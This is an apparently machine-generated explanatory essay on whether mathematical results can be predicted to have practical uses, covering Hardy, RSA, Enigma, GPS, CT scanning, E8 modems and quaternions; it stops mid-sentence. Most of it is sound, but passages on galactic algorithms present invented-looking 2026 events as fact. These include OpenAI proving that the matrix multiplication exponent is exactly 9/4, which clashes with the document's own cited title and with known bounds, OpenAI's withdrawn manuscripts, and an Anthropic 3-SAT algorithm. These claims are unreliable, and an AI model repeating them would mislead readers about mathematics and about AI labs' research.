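# Predicting which mathematical results will have practical value

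## What does it mean to predict that a mathematical result will be useful?

Predicting the practical value of mathematics means judging in advance whether a piece of mathematical work will be used outside mathematics, in technology, medicine, commerce, government or an applied science. Practical value does not include the work's worth as knowledge or art, or its use in proving other theorems, unless that leads to a use outside mathematics.

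People often judge, mostly in passing, whether a mathematical result will be useful, and funders do so routinely. In 2009 Alan Thorpe, then chair of Research Councils UK, said that the councils wanted researchers "to think about what the impact of their work will be". Peter Rowlett quotes this remark in *The unplanned impact of mathematics* (2011), a set of seven historical cases from members of the British Society for the History of Mathematics. He replies that nobody can guarantee in advance which pure mathematics will find an application. In most of the seven cases, the result was used in a way that the person who produced it did not intend. Such cases are suggestive, but we cannot tell from them how good foresight is unless we know what someone predicted and what would have counted as being wrong.

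### Theorems, conjectures and algorithms

A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved by logical steps from accepted starting points. A conjecture is one that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that the way grocers stack oranges packs equal spheres as tightly as possible. This remained a conjecture until Thomas Hales proved it in 1998.

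An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a person or a computer can follow to reach an answer. In *The Importance of Mathematics*, a lecture given in Paris in 2000, Gowers uses the example of colouring every node in a network red or blue so that no link joins two nodes of the same colour. Once one node is coloured red, its neighbours must be blue, their neighbours red, and so on. The colouring works unless this forces two linked nodes to have the same colour, in which case no valid colouring exists.

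A proved theorem stays available indefinitely. New evidence can overturn a medical guideline or an engineering rule of thumb, but a theorem needs no re-testing unless, as Rowlett notes, its proof contains a mistake. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the AI company OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry in October 2026 after a sign error came to light. But a correct theorem can be put to use long after it is proved. Euclid's *Elements* includes a proof that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in exactly one way. Cryptographers found a use for that fact in the 1970s, more than two thousand years later, and did not have to check whether it still held. Because a use could appear at any time, the claim that a correct theorem is useless has no natural end date.

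### Pure and applied

Pure mathematics is mathematics that people pursue without an intended use outside mathematics. The term describes their motive, which does not determine the content of the work. Gowers distinguishes what individual mathematicians want from what their work adds up to. He says that a typical mathematician does not try to be useful, which is very different from being useless. He also observes that researchers in practical-sounding areas often grow uncomfortable when asked for an application of their own work, rather than of a result in their general area. The label "applied" therefore does not guarantee use either. Runde, in *Why I don't like "pure mathematics"*, contrasts work with a clearly practical motive, keeping an airline's fleet in the air, with his own theorems on Banach algebras, which are clearly pure. He then argues that the line between the two blurs when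 one looks beyond immediate effects.

The same mathematics can be pure for one person and applied for another. In the 1970s the engineer Gordon Lang designed a modem around E8, a very dense packing of spheres in eight dimensions. Each signal was a list of eight numbers, which can be treated as a point in eight-dimensional space. Noise on the telephone line shifts the point a little. If every signal sits at the centre of its own sphere and the spheres do not overlap, the receiver can recover the message by choosing the nearest centre. Tighter packing makes room for more signals. The geometer Donald Coxeter had helped Lang understand the mathematics. Edmund Harriss, who tells the story in Rowlett's collection, reports that Coxeter was appalled to see his beautiful theories "sullied in this way".

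### Four routes to use

The modem shows one route from mathematics to use, and there are at least four.

- Someone applies the theorem directly. CT scanners build a picture of the inside of the body from measurements of absorbed X-rays, using mathematics that dates from 1917, as Saracco (2021), in *Is math useful?*, recounts.
- Someone reuses the method of proof. The red-and-blue argument might start as a proof that one particular network has no colouring, but a programmer can run the same argument on any network.
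- A science takes its language from mathematical concepts. Physicists describe the possible states of a quantum system as elements of a Hilbert space, an abstract structure that grew out of work on infinite sums of sine waves.
- Engineers learn what is impossible. Claude Shannon's work of 1948 puts a ceiling on the rate at which any code can carry data reliably over a noisy line, so designers know when to stop looking for a better one.

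Some of these routes are easier to trace afterwards than others. A scanner's software contains a recognisable formula, but a physicist who writes down a quantum state may cite no theorem at all. Impossibility results are also hard to trace, because part of their benefit is that people don't waste time attempting what they rule out.

Even when a result has clearly been used, it may be unclear how much it mattered. Its counterfactual value is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the result had not existed when someone needed it. The builders of the first CT scanners, in the early 1970s, needed a way to turn absorption measurements into an image. The counterfactual value of Radon's 1917 mathematics was a few months of scans if they could have worked out a method themselves in that time, or ten years of scans if they would have been stuck that long.

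### What a testable prediction needs

A prediction that can fail specifies a result, a kind of use, a date and a probability. An invented example is "there is a 3 percent chance that by 2050 a telecommunications standard will rely on Hales's theorem about stacked spheres". Without a date, the forecaster can always ask for more time. If the kind of use isn't specified, it is unclear whether a mention in a physics paper counts as success.

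Almost none of the famous predictions has all four. The number theorist G. H. Hardy was content that his field had no applications then or in the foreseeable future, but that covers a field rather than a result and gives no year. When Hales proved Kepler's conjecture, a greengrocer said on television that it was "a waste of time and taxpayers' money". That concerned one result, but it had no date or probability. Harriss replies that sphere packing is central to modern communication. His reply is about the whole subject, though, so the greengrocer could still be right about the proof. Lang's modem came some twenty years before Hales's proof and used a packing in eight dimensions, not three.

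The closest thing to a proper forecast is in Gowers's lecture, where an imaginary finance minister wants to cut any large area of mathematics with only a one in ten thousand chance of producing economic benefit within fifty years. This specifies a kind of use, a period and a probability, but it doesn't name an area, and Gowers offers it only to argue against the cut. It would also be very hard to check, because a single outcome cannot show that a probability was right. Forecasts have to be scored in bulk. If a forecaster gives each of 200 results a 5 percent chance, about ten should find a use. Checking chances of one in ten thousand would require tens of thousands of cases.

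With a date fixed, every forecast of "useful" or "useless" falls into one of four cells.

| | Finds a use by the date | Finds no use by the date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: useful | Hit | False alarm |
| Forecast: useless | Miss | Correct dismissal |

A miss is a useful result that someone predicted would be useless, and a false alarm is a useless result that someone predicted would be useful. How a prediction is classified can change over time. William Rowan Hamilton discovered quaternions, a system of four-part numbers, in 1843 and spent the rest of his life promoting them as useful for geometry, mechanics and optics. By 1900 most scientists had turned to vector calculus instead, so his forecast would have counted as a false alarm then. Programmers now use quaternions to compute rotations in computer games and robotics, so today it would count as a hit.

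Nobody records the cell for correct dismissals, the theorems that looked useless and stayed that way. They don't make good stories, so a collection of famous cases will leave them out (a selection effect, meaning a false impression that comes from how the cases were picked). Yet this cell is probably the fullest of the four. Runde, who defends curiosity-driven research, thinks that most pure mathematics will probably never affect the world outside the mathematical community, and then asks who can be sure in a particular case. Both points can be true, because the first is about the base rate (the share of all results of a given kind that find a use) and the second is about single results.

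The base rate matters when judging a forecaster. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 in every 1,000 theorems find a use. A forecaster who calls all 1,000 useless is right 980 times but gives a funder no help in choosing among them. A second forecaster picks out 50 as promising, and 10 of those find a use. This forecaster makes 50 errors (40 false alarms and 10 misses), compared with the first forecaster's 20. But a funder would much rather have the second forecaster's list, because one in five of its theorems finds a use, compared with one in fifty overall. The second forecaster also correctly dismisses 940 theorems, and leaving these out would make the forecaster look far worse, with 10 hits and 50 errors.

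### Better on paper, slower in practice

Part of the forecast for an algorithm seems calculable, because mathematicians can often work out how fast a procedure is without running it. Asymptotic running time describes how the number of steps grows as the input grows, ignoring constant factors. The two-colour procedure takes a number of steps proportional to n² for a network of n nodes, so roughly 10,000 steps for 100 nodes and a million for 1,000. With three colours the choices are no longer forced, and checking every possible colouring takes about 3ⁿ × n² steps. For 100 nodes that is about 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, which Gowers says would take all the world's computers far longer than the age of the universe.

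Such comparisons are simple because they ignore constant factors, but this can also make them misleading. Suppose method A takes n³ steps and method B takes 1,000 × n² steps. B has the better exponent, but on an input of size 100, A takes one million steps and B takes ten million. B takes fewer steps only when n exceeds 1,000. If its constant were a trillion instead of a thousand, B would take fewer steps only when n exceeded a trillion, and for most problems nobody has an input that large.

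B would then be a galactic algorithm, one that is faster than its rivals only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Lipton (2010) introduced the idea in *Galactic Algorithms* and credits the name to Ken Regan. A recent example concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of conditions, called clauses, each involving three variables. In October 2026 two papers gave algorithms whose running time grows more slowly than many researchers had thought possible. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated when one of them would overtake earlier methods. After his improvements, and in a favourable case with as many clauses as variables, the proved bound beats the best earlier methods only from about 2⁴²⁰ clauses. That number has 127 digits, compared with about 81 for the usual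 estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

It is not always easy to say which algorithms are galactic. Multiplying two n × n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. If each matrix is cut into four blocks, the ordinary method multiplies blocks eight times. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven block multiplications and some extra additions. Repeating this on smaller and smaller blocks lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. One round of Strassen's method already takes fewer operations at n = 16, with 7,872 against 7,936. But *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (Pogue and Nicolici, 2025) lists earlier implementations on ordinary processors and graphics chips that became faster only at sizes between 896 and 20,000. The operation count leaves out the time a machine spends computing, storing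 and fetching the intermediate matrices.

Lipton put Strassen's method on his list of galactic algorithms in 2010. In the comments, Michael Mitzenmacher, who set it as a programming exercise every year, objected that his students got a clear gain on matrices a few hundred rows wide. Other readers replied that the students were comparing it with a slow version of the ordinary method. One calculated that if careful programming makes the ordinary method ten times faster, Strassen's better exponent makes up the difference only at about 155,000 rows. They could all be right, since they were comparing Strassen's method with different programs. Fifteen years later, Pogue and Nicolici designed circuits that do the extra additions alongside the multiplications, which saves hardware on matrices as small as 24 by 24.

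Many researchers expected the exponent for matrix multiplication to come down to 2, but OpenAI proved in November 2026 that it is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm whose exponent can be made as close to 9/4 as desired, though Pass describes it as galactic because the constants are enormous. Maier expects no change in practical computing, which is a reasonable forecast about running the algorithm. But Lipton defends galactic algorithms on the grounds that their techniques often go into other algorithms that people do run. A forecaster who considers only direct application could therefore be right about the algorithm and still miss a use for the ideas in its proof.

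## What happened to mathematics that was thought useless?

The best-known prediction that a branch of mathematics would stay useless comes from *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy's short defence of mathematics as a creative art. Hardy worked at Cambridge on number theory, the study of whole numbers and especially of primes. What he wrote was more careful than the boast people often remember, that number theory would never find an application, and part of it has held up well. *An Annotated Mathematician's Apology* (Hardy and Cain, 2019) reprints the essay with notes by Alan Cain, along with an earlier article that Hardy built it around.

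### What Hardy predicted

In 1940, Hardy called a subject useful if its development adds, even indirectly, to people's material comfort. He judged relativity and quantum mechanics to be almost as useless as number theory by that test, "at present at any rate". But he warned that "Time may change all this", and pointed out that nobody had foreseen how physicists would use matrices and groups.

Hardy's actual forecast in *A Mathematician's Apology* was about war. He wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that "it seems very unlikely that anyone will do so for many years". His January 1940 article also listed quantum mechanics, which he dropped from the book, although he wrote in the preface that he had left the section unaltered. He gave no date or probability more precise than "many years" and "very unlikely". He was blunter about his own work,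 writing that no discovery of his had made, or was likely to make, "the least difference to the amenity of the world".

Hardy also had a general thesis about which mathematics people use. He thought that the "dull and elementary parts" count for practical life, meaning school algebra, calculus and whatever else a good engineer needs. The "real" mathematics of Fermat, Euler, Gauss, Abel and Riemann was almost wholly useless. One of his arguments concerned size. Engineers work with approximations, and he thought ten significant figures a generous allowance. He counted 50,847,478 primes below a billion and said that an engineer could be perfectly happy without the rest. (The correct count is 50,847,534.)

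Hardy wrote that no mathematician would be foolish enough to regret an application that relieved suffering. As a pacifist, he took comfort in thinking that number theory could do no harm. Cain collects twenty quotations from later writers, many of whom say that Hardy took pride in useless work or hoped nobody would ever apply it. Cain concludes that Hardy was wrong only about how likely military uses were and how soon they would come. That is a fair defence of Hardy's views on beauty, but not of his forecast, because a forecast consists almost entirely of a probability and a timescale.

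### How RSA works

The most famous use of number theory is keeping messages secret on a public network. With older ciphers, the sender and receiver had to share a secret key in advance, so somebody had to deliver it. In a public-key system, the receiver publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second, private key that unlocks it. *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, by Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, gave a practical way to do this, now known by their initials as RSA.

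The method uses arithmetic with remainders. Dividing 4,225 by 3,233 leaves a remainder of 992, so 4,225 and 992 count as the same number "modulo 3,233".

1. The receiver picks two primes, p = 61 and q = 53, and multiplies them to get n = 3233.
2. The receiver calculates (p − 1) × (q − 1) = 60 × 52 = 3120.
3. The receiver picks an exponent that shares no factor with 3120, say e = 17, and finds a second exponent d for which e × d leaves remainder 1 on division by 3120. The answer is d = 2753, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1.
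4. The receiver publishes n and e, and keeps p, q and d secret.
5. The sender writes the message as a number smaller than n, say 65, and computes 65¹⁷ modulo 3233. Repeated squaring keeps the numbers small: 65² gives 992, 65⁴ gives 1232, 65⁸ gives 1547 and 65¹⁶ gives 789. One more multiplication by 65 gives 51,285, which leaves remainder 2790. The sender transmits 2790.
6. The receiver computes 2790²⁷⁵³ modulo 3233 in the same way and gets back 65.

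The last step works because of a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763, extending a result that Pierre de Fermat had stated in 1640. Here it implies that any number sharing no factor with 3233, when raised to the power 3120, leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3233. Locking and unlocking together raise 65 to the power 17 × 2753 = 46,801, which is 15 × 3120 + 1. Each 3120 contributes a factor of 1 and the extra 1 contributes a factor of 65, so the remainder is 65.

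An eavesdropper who can split n into its two primes can find d just as the receiver did. If n is 3233, the eavesdropper has to try at most 16 primes. Rivest and colleagues recommended using primes of about 100 digits each, so that n has about 200. They calculated that the fastest factoring method they knew would then need about 1.2 × 10²³ steps, or 3.8 billion years at a million steps a second.

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman could not prove that factoring is hard. They counted it as partial certification of their system that famous mathematicians, including Fermat and Legendre, had worked on the problem for three hundred years without finding a fast method. That failure in pure mathematics was now useful as evidence that a code was secure. Their estimate of how long factoring would take was too optimistic, since a German team factored a 200-digit number of the type RSA uses in 2005. Typical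 RSA keys now have more than 600 digits. Engineers are moving from RSA to other systems, including lattice-based ones, because a large quantum computer could factor even numbers of that size quickly.

Hardy's argument about the engineer fails for RSA, which needs primes far above a billion and needs every digit of them, since an approximation to their product n is useless. Hardy was thinking of applications that measure things, where small numbers and a few decimal places are enough. Cryptographers choose enormous numbers because the difficulty of working backwards from them stops an eavesdropper from reading the message.

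### Discovered in secret, then in public

The British found this method first. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that managing huge quantities of secret keys was "a headache for the armed forces" in the 1960s. Like everyone else, he assumed that two people could not communicate securely without sharing a secret. He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from the Bell telephone company, which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver, who knew what the noise was, could subtract it. Ellis realised that the receiver could take part in the encryption. In 1970 he showed that this was possible for written messages too, using imaginary look-up tables far too large to build.

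For a practical version, Ellis needed a calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo. He left that to others "because of the weakness of my number theory". Clifford Cocks arrived at GCHQ in 1973, having just given up a doctorate in number theory at Oxford. A colleague described the problem to him, and he worked out the basis of a solution at home that evening. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, set it out in a few paragraphs dated 20 November. His version is a special case of RSA in which the public exponent e is n itself. (The NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, a tribute from the American signals agency, credits the factoring method to Ellis, but Ellis himself gives the credit to Cocks.)

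GCHQ did not use the application Cocks had found. He recalls in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency thought seriously about how to use it but decided it was too expensive. The computers of the time would have needed special hardware and would still have been slow. Hardly anyone outside government wanted cryptography. Cocks says that even he had no idea how important the work would become. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997.

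Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. Rivest and colleagues, who did not know of Cocks's work, produced a working system in April 1977 and published it in a journal the following year. Euler's theorem was 210 years old when Cocks used it in secret, and 214 when Rivest and colleagues used it publicly.

Cocks had been working on elliptic curves at Oxford, and left partly because it would have taken him so long to do anything useful. In 1985 Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed using elliptic curves for cryptography. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2. A straight line through two points on the curve usually meets it at a third, and reflecting that point in the horizontal axis gives a rule for "adding" the first two. The same rule works with remainders. Modulo 17, adding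 the point (5, 1) to itself gives (6, 3), adding (5, 1) again gives (10, 6), and the sequence repeats every 19 steps.

On a large enough curve, a computer can quickly jump ahead by an enormous number of steps, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to work out how many steps separate two given points. The number of steps is the private key. A key of 256 bits (binary digits) gives about as much protection as an RSA key of 3,072 bits.

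### Ciphers that existed before 1940

Hardy also claimed that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory by 1940. This is questionable, because in 1929 the American mathematician Lester Hill had published a cipher that consists entirely of modular arithmetic. The sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and encrypts the message two letters at a time. A pair (x, y) might become (3x + 3y, 2x + 5y), modulo 26. HE, or (7, 4), becomes (33, 34), which reduces to (7, 8), or HI. The receiver can reverse this because the determinant of the four multipliers, 3 × 5 − 3 × 2 = 9, shares no factor with 26 other than 1.

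Hill had already applied number theory to cryptography, in a journal that any mathematician could read. His cipher saw little practical use, though, and its number theory is elementary enough that Hardy might have dismissed it as "trivial", his word for the kind of mathematics that has military uses.

Marian Rejewski used group theory to work out the wiring of Enigma, the German military cipher machine, in late 1932, although a common story credits number theory with breaking it. He used the theory of permutations, or rearrangements, with the help of documents from French intelligence. Dr. Drang (2010), in *Unintended Consequences of Math*, an engineer's blog post about a BBC radio programme, rightly complains that the link the programme drew between primes and cryptography was "basically some hand-waving about Alan Turing".

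German operators typed a three-letter setting twice at the start of each message, so the first and fourth letters of the coded text were the same letter enciphered at two different positions of the machine. With enough messages from one day, Rejewski could list which fourth letter went with each first letter. Following the list from letter to letter produced closed loops. The machine's plugboard, which swapped pairs of letters and accounted for most of its enormous number of settings, changed the letters in the loops but not their lengths. The lengths depended only on the rotors, which had 105,456 possible arrangements, few enough for the Poles to catalogue. This argument uses no primes or factoring. Turing's later method started from a guess at part of the message and eliminated settings that led to a contradiction.

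Hardy's statement that "real mathematics has no effects on war" was already doubtful when he wrote it, because Polish codebreakers had used group theory to break the Enigma cipher. Their work stayed secret for decades, so he could not have known about it.

### How Hardy's claims have fared

Hardy's forecast that number theory would have no warlike use for many years was more accurate than its reputation suggests. Cocks found his method 33 years later, and most people would call that many years. A military use did eventually appear, since Ellis had started from a problem of the armed forces. The interval is shorter if error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged message, count as a warlike purpose. Engineers were using number theory to design them by the 1960s, though the study of such codes began only around the time of Hardy's death in 1947.

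Hardy's claim that relativity was useless held up less well. In December 1938 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used Einstein's formula relating mass and energy to estimate how much energy a splitting uranium nucleus releases. The first atomic bombs exploded in 1945, five years after the *Apology*. Physicists could also measure that energy directly, so how much the bomb owed to relativity is debatable. The bomb clearly depended on nuclear physics and therefore on quantum mechanics, which Hardy had dropped from his list. The reviewer for Plus (*'A mathematician's apology'*, 2016) agrees with Hardy that neither theory had peacetime uses in his time, but thinks both do now, and gives satellite navigation and the internet as examples.

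Hardy was most clearly wrong about his own work. In 1908 the geneticist Reginald Punnett asked him a question about inheritance, which he answered in a letter to the journal *Science*. He showed that if a gene has two versions, with frequencies p and q, and people mate at random, the next generation contains the three possible pairs of versions in the proportions p², 2pq and q², and these proportions then stay the same. Geneticists use this result, now called the Hardy–Weinberg law, to estimate how many people carry a disease without having it. If a recessive disease affects one birth in 10,000, then q² = 1/10,000 and q = 1/100, so the proportion of carriers is 2pq, or about one person in 50. Hardy thought the point "very simple", and Cain doubts that he ever learned how famous the law became.

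The law and RSA are both good evidence for Hardy's other thesis, that the elementary parts of mathematics are the ones people use. RSA's proof of correctness relies on eighteenth-century mathematics, for which Rivest and colleagues refer the reader to an introductory textbook. Rejewski's fact about loops is also taught early in a first course on its subject. Overall, the record supports this thesis better than Hardy's first one.

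Fermat and Euler, though, are the first two names on Hardy's list of real mathematicians, so elementary mathematics is not always dull. RSA also involves some deeper results. To find a 100-digit prime, a computer tests random odd numbers until one passes. Rivest and colleagues used the prime number theorem to show that this will take about 115 tries. Hardy had used this theorem, first proved in 1896, as his example of a deep result. Users could have found the number of tries by experiment, so RSA would have worked without the proof. But the test that Rivest and colleagues recommended relies on the law of quadratic reciprocity, which Gauss proved and Hardy considered beautiful. In a 1970 article that Cain discusses, Norman Levinson pointed out that the same law has a role in error-correcting codes.

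Elliptic curves depart even further from Hardy's picture. A designer needs to know how many points a curve has, because some totals make the system easy to break. Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s that, modulo a prime p, the number of points differs from p + 1 by at most 2√p, and the algorithms that count the points build on his work. By his theorem, the small curve above must have between 10 and 26 points, and it has 19. The best published method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers uses algebraic number theory, and RSA keys have to be long enough to withstand it. The basic operation of these systems is fairly elementary, but choosing safe curves and key lengths takes mathematics that Hardy would have called real.

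Hardy also reached what he called a "rather curious" conclusion, that pure mathematics is on the whole more useful than applied, because students learn their technique mainly through it. GCHQ's work on public-key encryption supports this. Its solution came from a man trained in number theory, who thought of using factoring when he saw the problem. A list of applied theorems would miss this benefit, because it came through his training.

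### Was the earlier mathematics actually drawn on?

Rivest and colleagues used Euler's theorem and cited it, so they clearly drew on earlier mathematics. In other stories the connection is much weaker. Dr. Drang objects to an account in which sixteenth-century work on cubic equations led to the electric chair. Square roots of negative numbers turned up in the solutions, and engineers later found them convenient for analysing alternating current. But the analysis can be done without them, and the first design for an electric chair came before anyone had used them that way, so the work on cubics did not lead to the chair.

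Rowlett asked historians of mathematics for unsung stories, so he excluded number theory in cryptography as too familiar. Several of the seven stories he collected are not about mathematics that people had thought useless. The founders of quaternions and knot theory, for example, had hoped their work would be useful. Probability theory began with questions from gamblers, which Drang counts as intensely practical.

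Even so, insurers drew on probability theory for something the gamblers had not asked about. They used to limit the number of policies they sold, because each one seemed to add to the danger of ruin. Jakob Bernoulli's law of large numbers, published in 1713, implied that selling more policies makes the business safer. If 100 houses each have a 1 percent chance of burning down in a year, the insurer expects one fire, but two or three would not be very surprising. With 10,000 independent houses, it expects 100 fires, and the typical variation is only about 10. Relative to the expected number of fires, the typical variation has fallen from about 100 percent to 10 percent.

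Another story is about Juan Parrondo's discovery in 1996 that a gambler can win by alternating between two losing games. In 2011 researchers were still investigating its applications to epidemics and share prices, so it was promising but not yet clearly in use. The collection's two remaining stories, on curved space and sphere packing, look more like unplanned use. The medical scanner, which Rowlett's contributors do not discuss, is a useful comparison.

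### Riemann's geometry and the satellite clocks

In 1854 Bernhard Riemann gave a lecture that introduced a new way to describe curved spaces with any number of dimensions. It starts with a rule for measuring very short distances. On a flat sheet, a small step of dx across and dy up covers a distance ds, where ds² = dx² + dy². On a globe of radius R, a small change in latitude (dθ) and longitude (dφ) gives ds² = R²dθ² + R²cos²θ dφ². The factor cos²θ appears because lines of longitude get closer together towards the poles. Riemann showed that the curvature of a space can be calculated from this kind of rule alone, without looking at the space from outside.

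Graham Hoare, who tells this story in Rowlett's collection, notes that Riemann thought his spaces might describe the physical world. Riemann's geometry is therefore a poor example of mathematics whose creator saw no use for it, although he almost certainly did not foresee its use for satellites. From 1892 Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro, later joined by Tullio Levi-Civita, developed the methods of calculation that physicists would need.

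Einstein drew on this work. He realised in 1907 that the effects of gravity are indistinguishable from those of acceleration, but he lacked the mathematics to build a full theory. In 1912 he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help, and they used the methods of Ricci-Curbastro and Levi-Civita to treat gravity as curvature in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Einstein completed the general theory of relativity in 1915. The collaboration with Grossmann is strong evidence against Dr. Drang's view that the link between non-Euclidean geometry and relativity is interesting but not one of cause and effect.

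The standard example of a practical use is GPS, the American satellite navigation system. A receiver works out its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so the clocks must be extremely accurate. Gravity is weaker at the height of the satellites, which makes their clocks gain about 45.7 microseconds a day compared with clocks on the ground. The satellites' speed makes the clocks lose about 7.2 microseconds a day. Engineers correct for the net gain of about 38.5 microseconds a day by setting the clocks to run slightly slow before launch.

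Light travels about 11.5 kilometres in that time, but an error shared by all the satellites mostly cancels out when a receiver calculates the error in its own clock. The common claim in popular accounts that uncorrected positions would drift by that distance every day is therefore misleading. The system would still need correcting, because it also distributes accurate time and the satellites' orbits differ slightly.

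Riemann's geometry was essential to general relativity, but it probably made only a modest difference to GPS. Einstein worked out the effect of gravity on clocks in 1907, five years before he took up Riemann's geometry, and that simpler argument is accurate enough to give the 45.7 microseconds. Engineers would also have noticed the drift without any theory, and though puzzled, they could have used the measured figure to correct for it. In 1977 the US Navy launched a test satellite with a correction that could be switched on from the ground, and left the correction off for about twenty days. The clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, while relativity predicted 446.5.

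### Radon's transform and the CT scanner

A CT scanner measures the total amount of absorbing material along the path of each X-ray beam, but not where on the path the material lies. To make an image, it has to calculate the density at each point from these totals.

A small example shows that this is possible. A square is divided into four cells, with densities a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. Beams along the rows give a + b = 5 and c + d = 9. A beam down the left column gives a + c = 7, and a diagonal beam gives a + d = 4. Adding the last two equations gives 2a + c + d = 11, and since c + d = 9, a must be 1. The other densities are then b = 4, c = 6 and d = 3.

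In 1917 the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon solved the problem for a continuous image. Choose a point, take all the lines that pass at distance r from it, and let F(r) be the average of their totals. Then the density at the point is

f = −(1/π) ∫₀^∞ F′(r)/r dr,

where F′(r) is the rate at which the average changes with distance. With the totals for every line, this formula recovers the whole picture.

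CT uses the same mathematics as Radon's theorem and is often given as a direct application of it, but the inventors did not get the mathematics from Radon. Allan Cormack, a physicist in Cape Town, became interested in the problem in the 1950s while working part-time at a hospital. He looked for an existing solution, found none and derived his own, which he published in 1963 and 1964. Hardly anyone responded. He learned of Radon's paper only in the early 1970s. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, built the first clinical scanner without using the work of either man. His computer treated the image as a grid of cells and solved a huge set of equations like the four above by successive approximation. The machine scanned its first patient in 1971, and Cormack and Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in 1979.

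So Radon's paper made almost no difference to the first scanners. People who needed the answer could work it out, as the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell had also done in 1956 to map the Sun. Later scanners used a faster procedure that is mathematically equivalent to Radon's formula, but others had rediscovered the formula by then. Finding the 1917 paper would have saved Cormack some work, but he would still have lacked an affordable computer and an audience, which seem to have mattered more to the date of the first scanner.

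### E8 and the telephone modem

Gordon Lang, the engineer in the sphere-packing case, clearly went looking for the mathematics. Edmund Harriss writes in Rowlett's collection that Lang was gathering all the mathematics he could find in the 1960s, well before he built his E8 modem with Coxeter's help.

The sphere centres in E8 are the lists of eight numbers that are either all whole or all halfway between whole numbers, and whose sum is even. The closest centres are √2 apart, and each sphere touches 240 others. In 1979 Andrew Odlyzko and Neil Sloane proved that 240 is the maximum for equal spheres in eight dimensions.

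E8 fits the same number of centres into a given volume as the ordinary grid, which consists of all lists of eight whole numbers. The closest centres are 1 apart in the grid and about 41 percent farther apart in E8. A modem using E8 can therefore send roughly as many different signals at the same power, with wider gaps between them. Noise power grows with the square of the distance it pushes a signal, so the line can be about twice as noisy before the receiver confuses neighbouring signals as often as it would with the grid.

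Mathematicians had known of this arrangement since the 1870s, about a century before Lang used it. He did not need a proof that it was the densest possible packing in eight dimensions. Maryna Viazovska proved that only in 2016, and her proof made no difference to modems that already worked. It does mean that designers have no reason to look for a denser packing in eight dimensions.

Coxeter was reportedly dismayed to see his theories used in a telephone modem, an attitude that people wrongly attribute to Hardy. Harriss gives no source for Coxeter's remark, so it may have been exaggerated.

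Harriss credits Lang's E8 modem with helping to open up the internet because it sent data over ordinary telephone lines instead of special cables, but slower modems could already do that. The 1984 international standard for faster modems, V.32, used a different technique, trellis coding, which Gottfried Ungerboeck had developed at IBM. Trellis coding protects data from noise by restricting which signals may follow one another. Lang did use E8 deliberately, but fast modems would probably have arrived at about the same time without it.

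## What happened to mathematics that was expected to be useful?

Mathematicians and journalists have also expected too much of some mathematics. William Rowan Hamilton hoped that quaternions would be useful in much of physics. Lord Kelvin thought that knots might explain the chemical elements. In 1979 newspapers suggested that a Soviet algorithm would change industrial planning. None of these forecasts came true as expected, but some of the mathematics later proved useful for something else, so it is not always clear which forecasts to count as false alarms.

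### Quaternions

A quaternion has the form a + bi + cj + dk, where a, b, c and d are ordinary numbers and i² = j² = k² = ijk = −1. Under these rules, ij = k but ji = −k, so the order of multiplication matters, unlike with ordinary numbers. Order often matters for physical actions too. History Ireland's *William Rowan Hamilton* gives the example of diving into an empty swimming pool and then turning on the water.

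Peter Guthrie Tait, a physicist at Edinburgh, was Hamilton's most determined follower. He applied quaternions to optics in 1859 and to electromagnetism in 1860. His friend William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was unconvinced. The two men agreed to use quaternions wherever they were helpful in their *Treatise on Natural Philosophy* (1867), but the book contains none, as Mark McCartney and Tony Mann note in Rowlett's collection. In 1892 Kelvin wrote that quaternions "have been an unmixed evil to those who have touched them".

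James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the equations of electromagnetism, made a more careful forecast. He compared the invention of quaternions with Descartes's invention of coordinates, but he was praising the ideas, which he distinguished from the "operations and symbols". That is roughly how things turned out. If u and v are quaternions with no ordinary-number part, their product is

uv = −(u · v) + (u × v),

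where u · v is a single number and u × v is a new direction in space. In the 1880s Josiah Willard Gibbs and Oliver Heaviside separated the two parts and treated each as a product in its own right. Physicists use the first to calculate the work done by a force and the second to calculate how strongly a force twists something. Gibbs had met quaternions in Maxwell's writings and decided that physicists needed the parts but not the whole. So the vector calculus that displaced quaternions came partly from quaternions. (Hermann Grassmann had published a rival system in 1844, so physicists would probably have had vectors anyway.)

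Quaternions came back because they are good at describing rotations. To turn an object through an angle θ about some axis, a program uses the quaternion cos(θ/2) + sin(θ/2)u, where u gives the direction of the axis. Multiplying two such quaternions combines the two turns. A quarter turn about the z-axis is (1 + k)/√2, and a quarter turn about the x-axis is (1 + i)/√2. Doing the z turn and then the x turn gives

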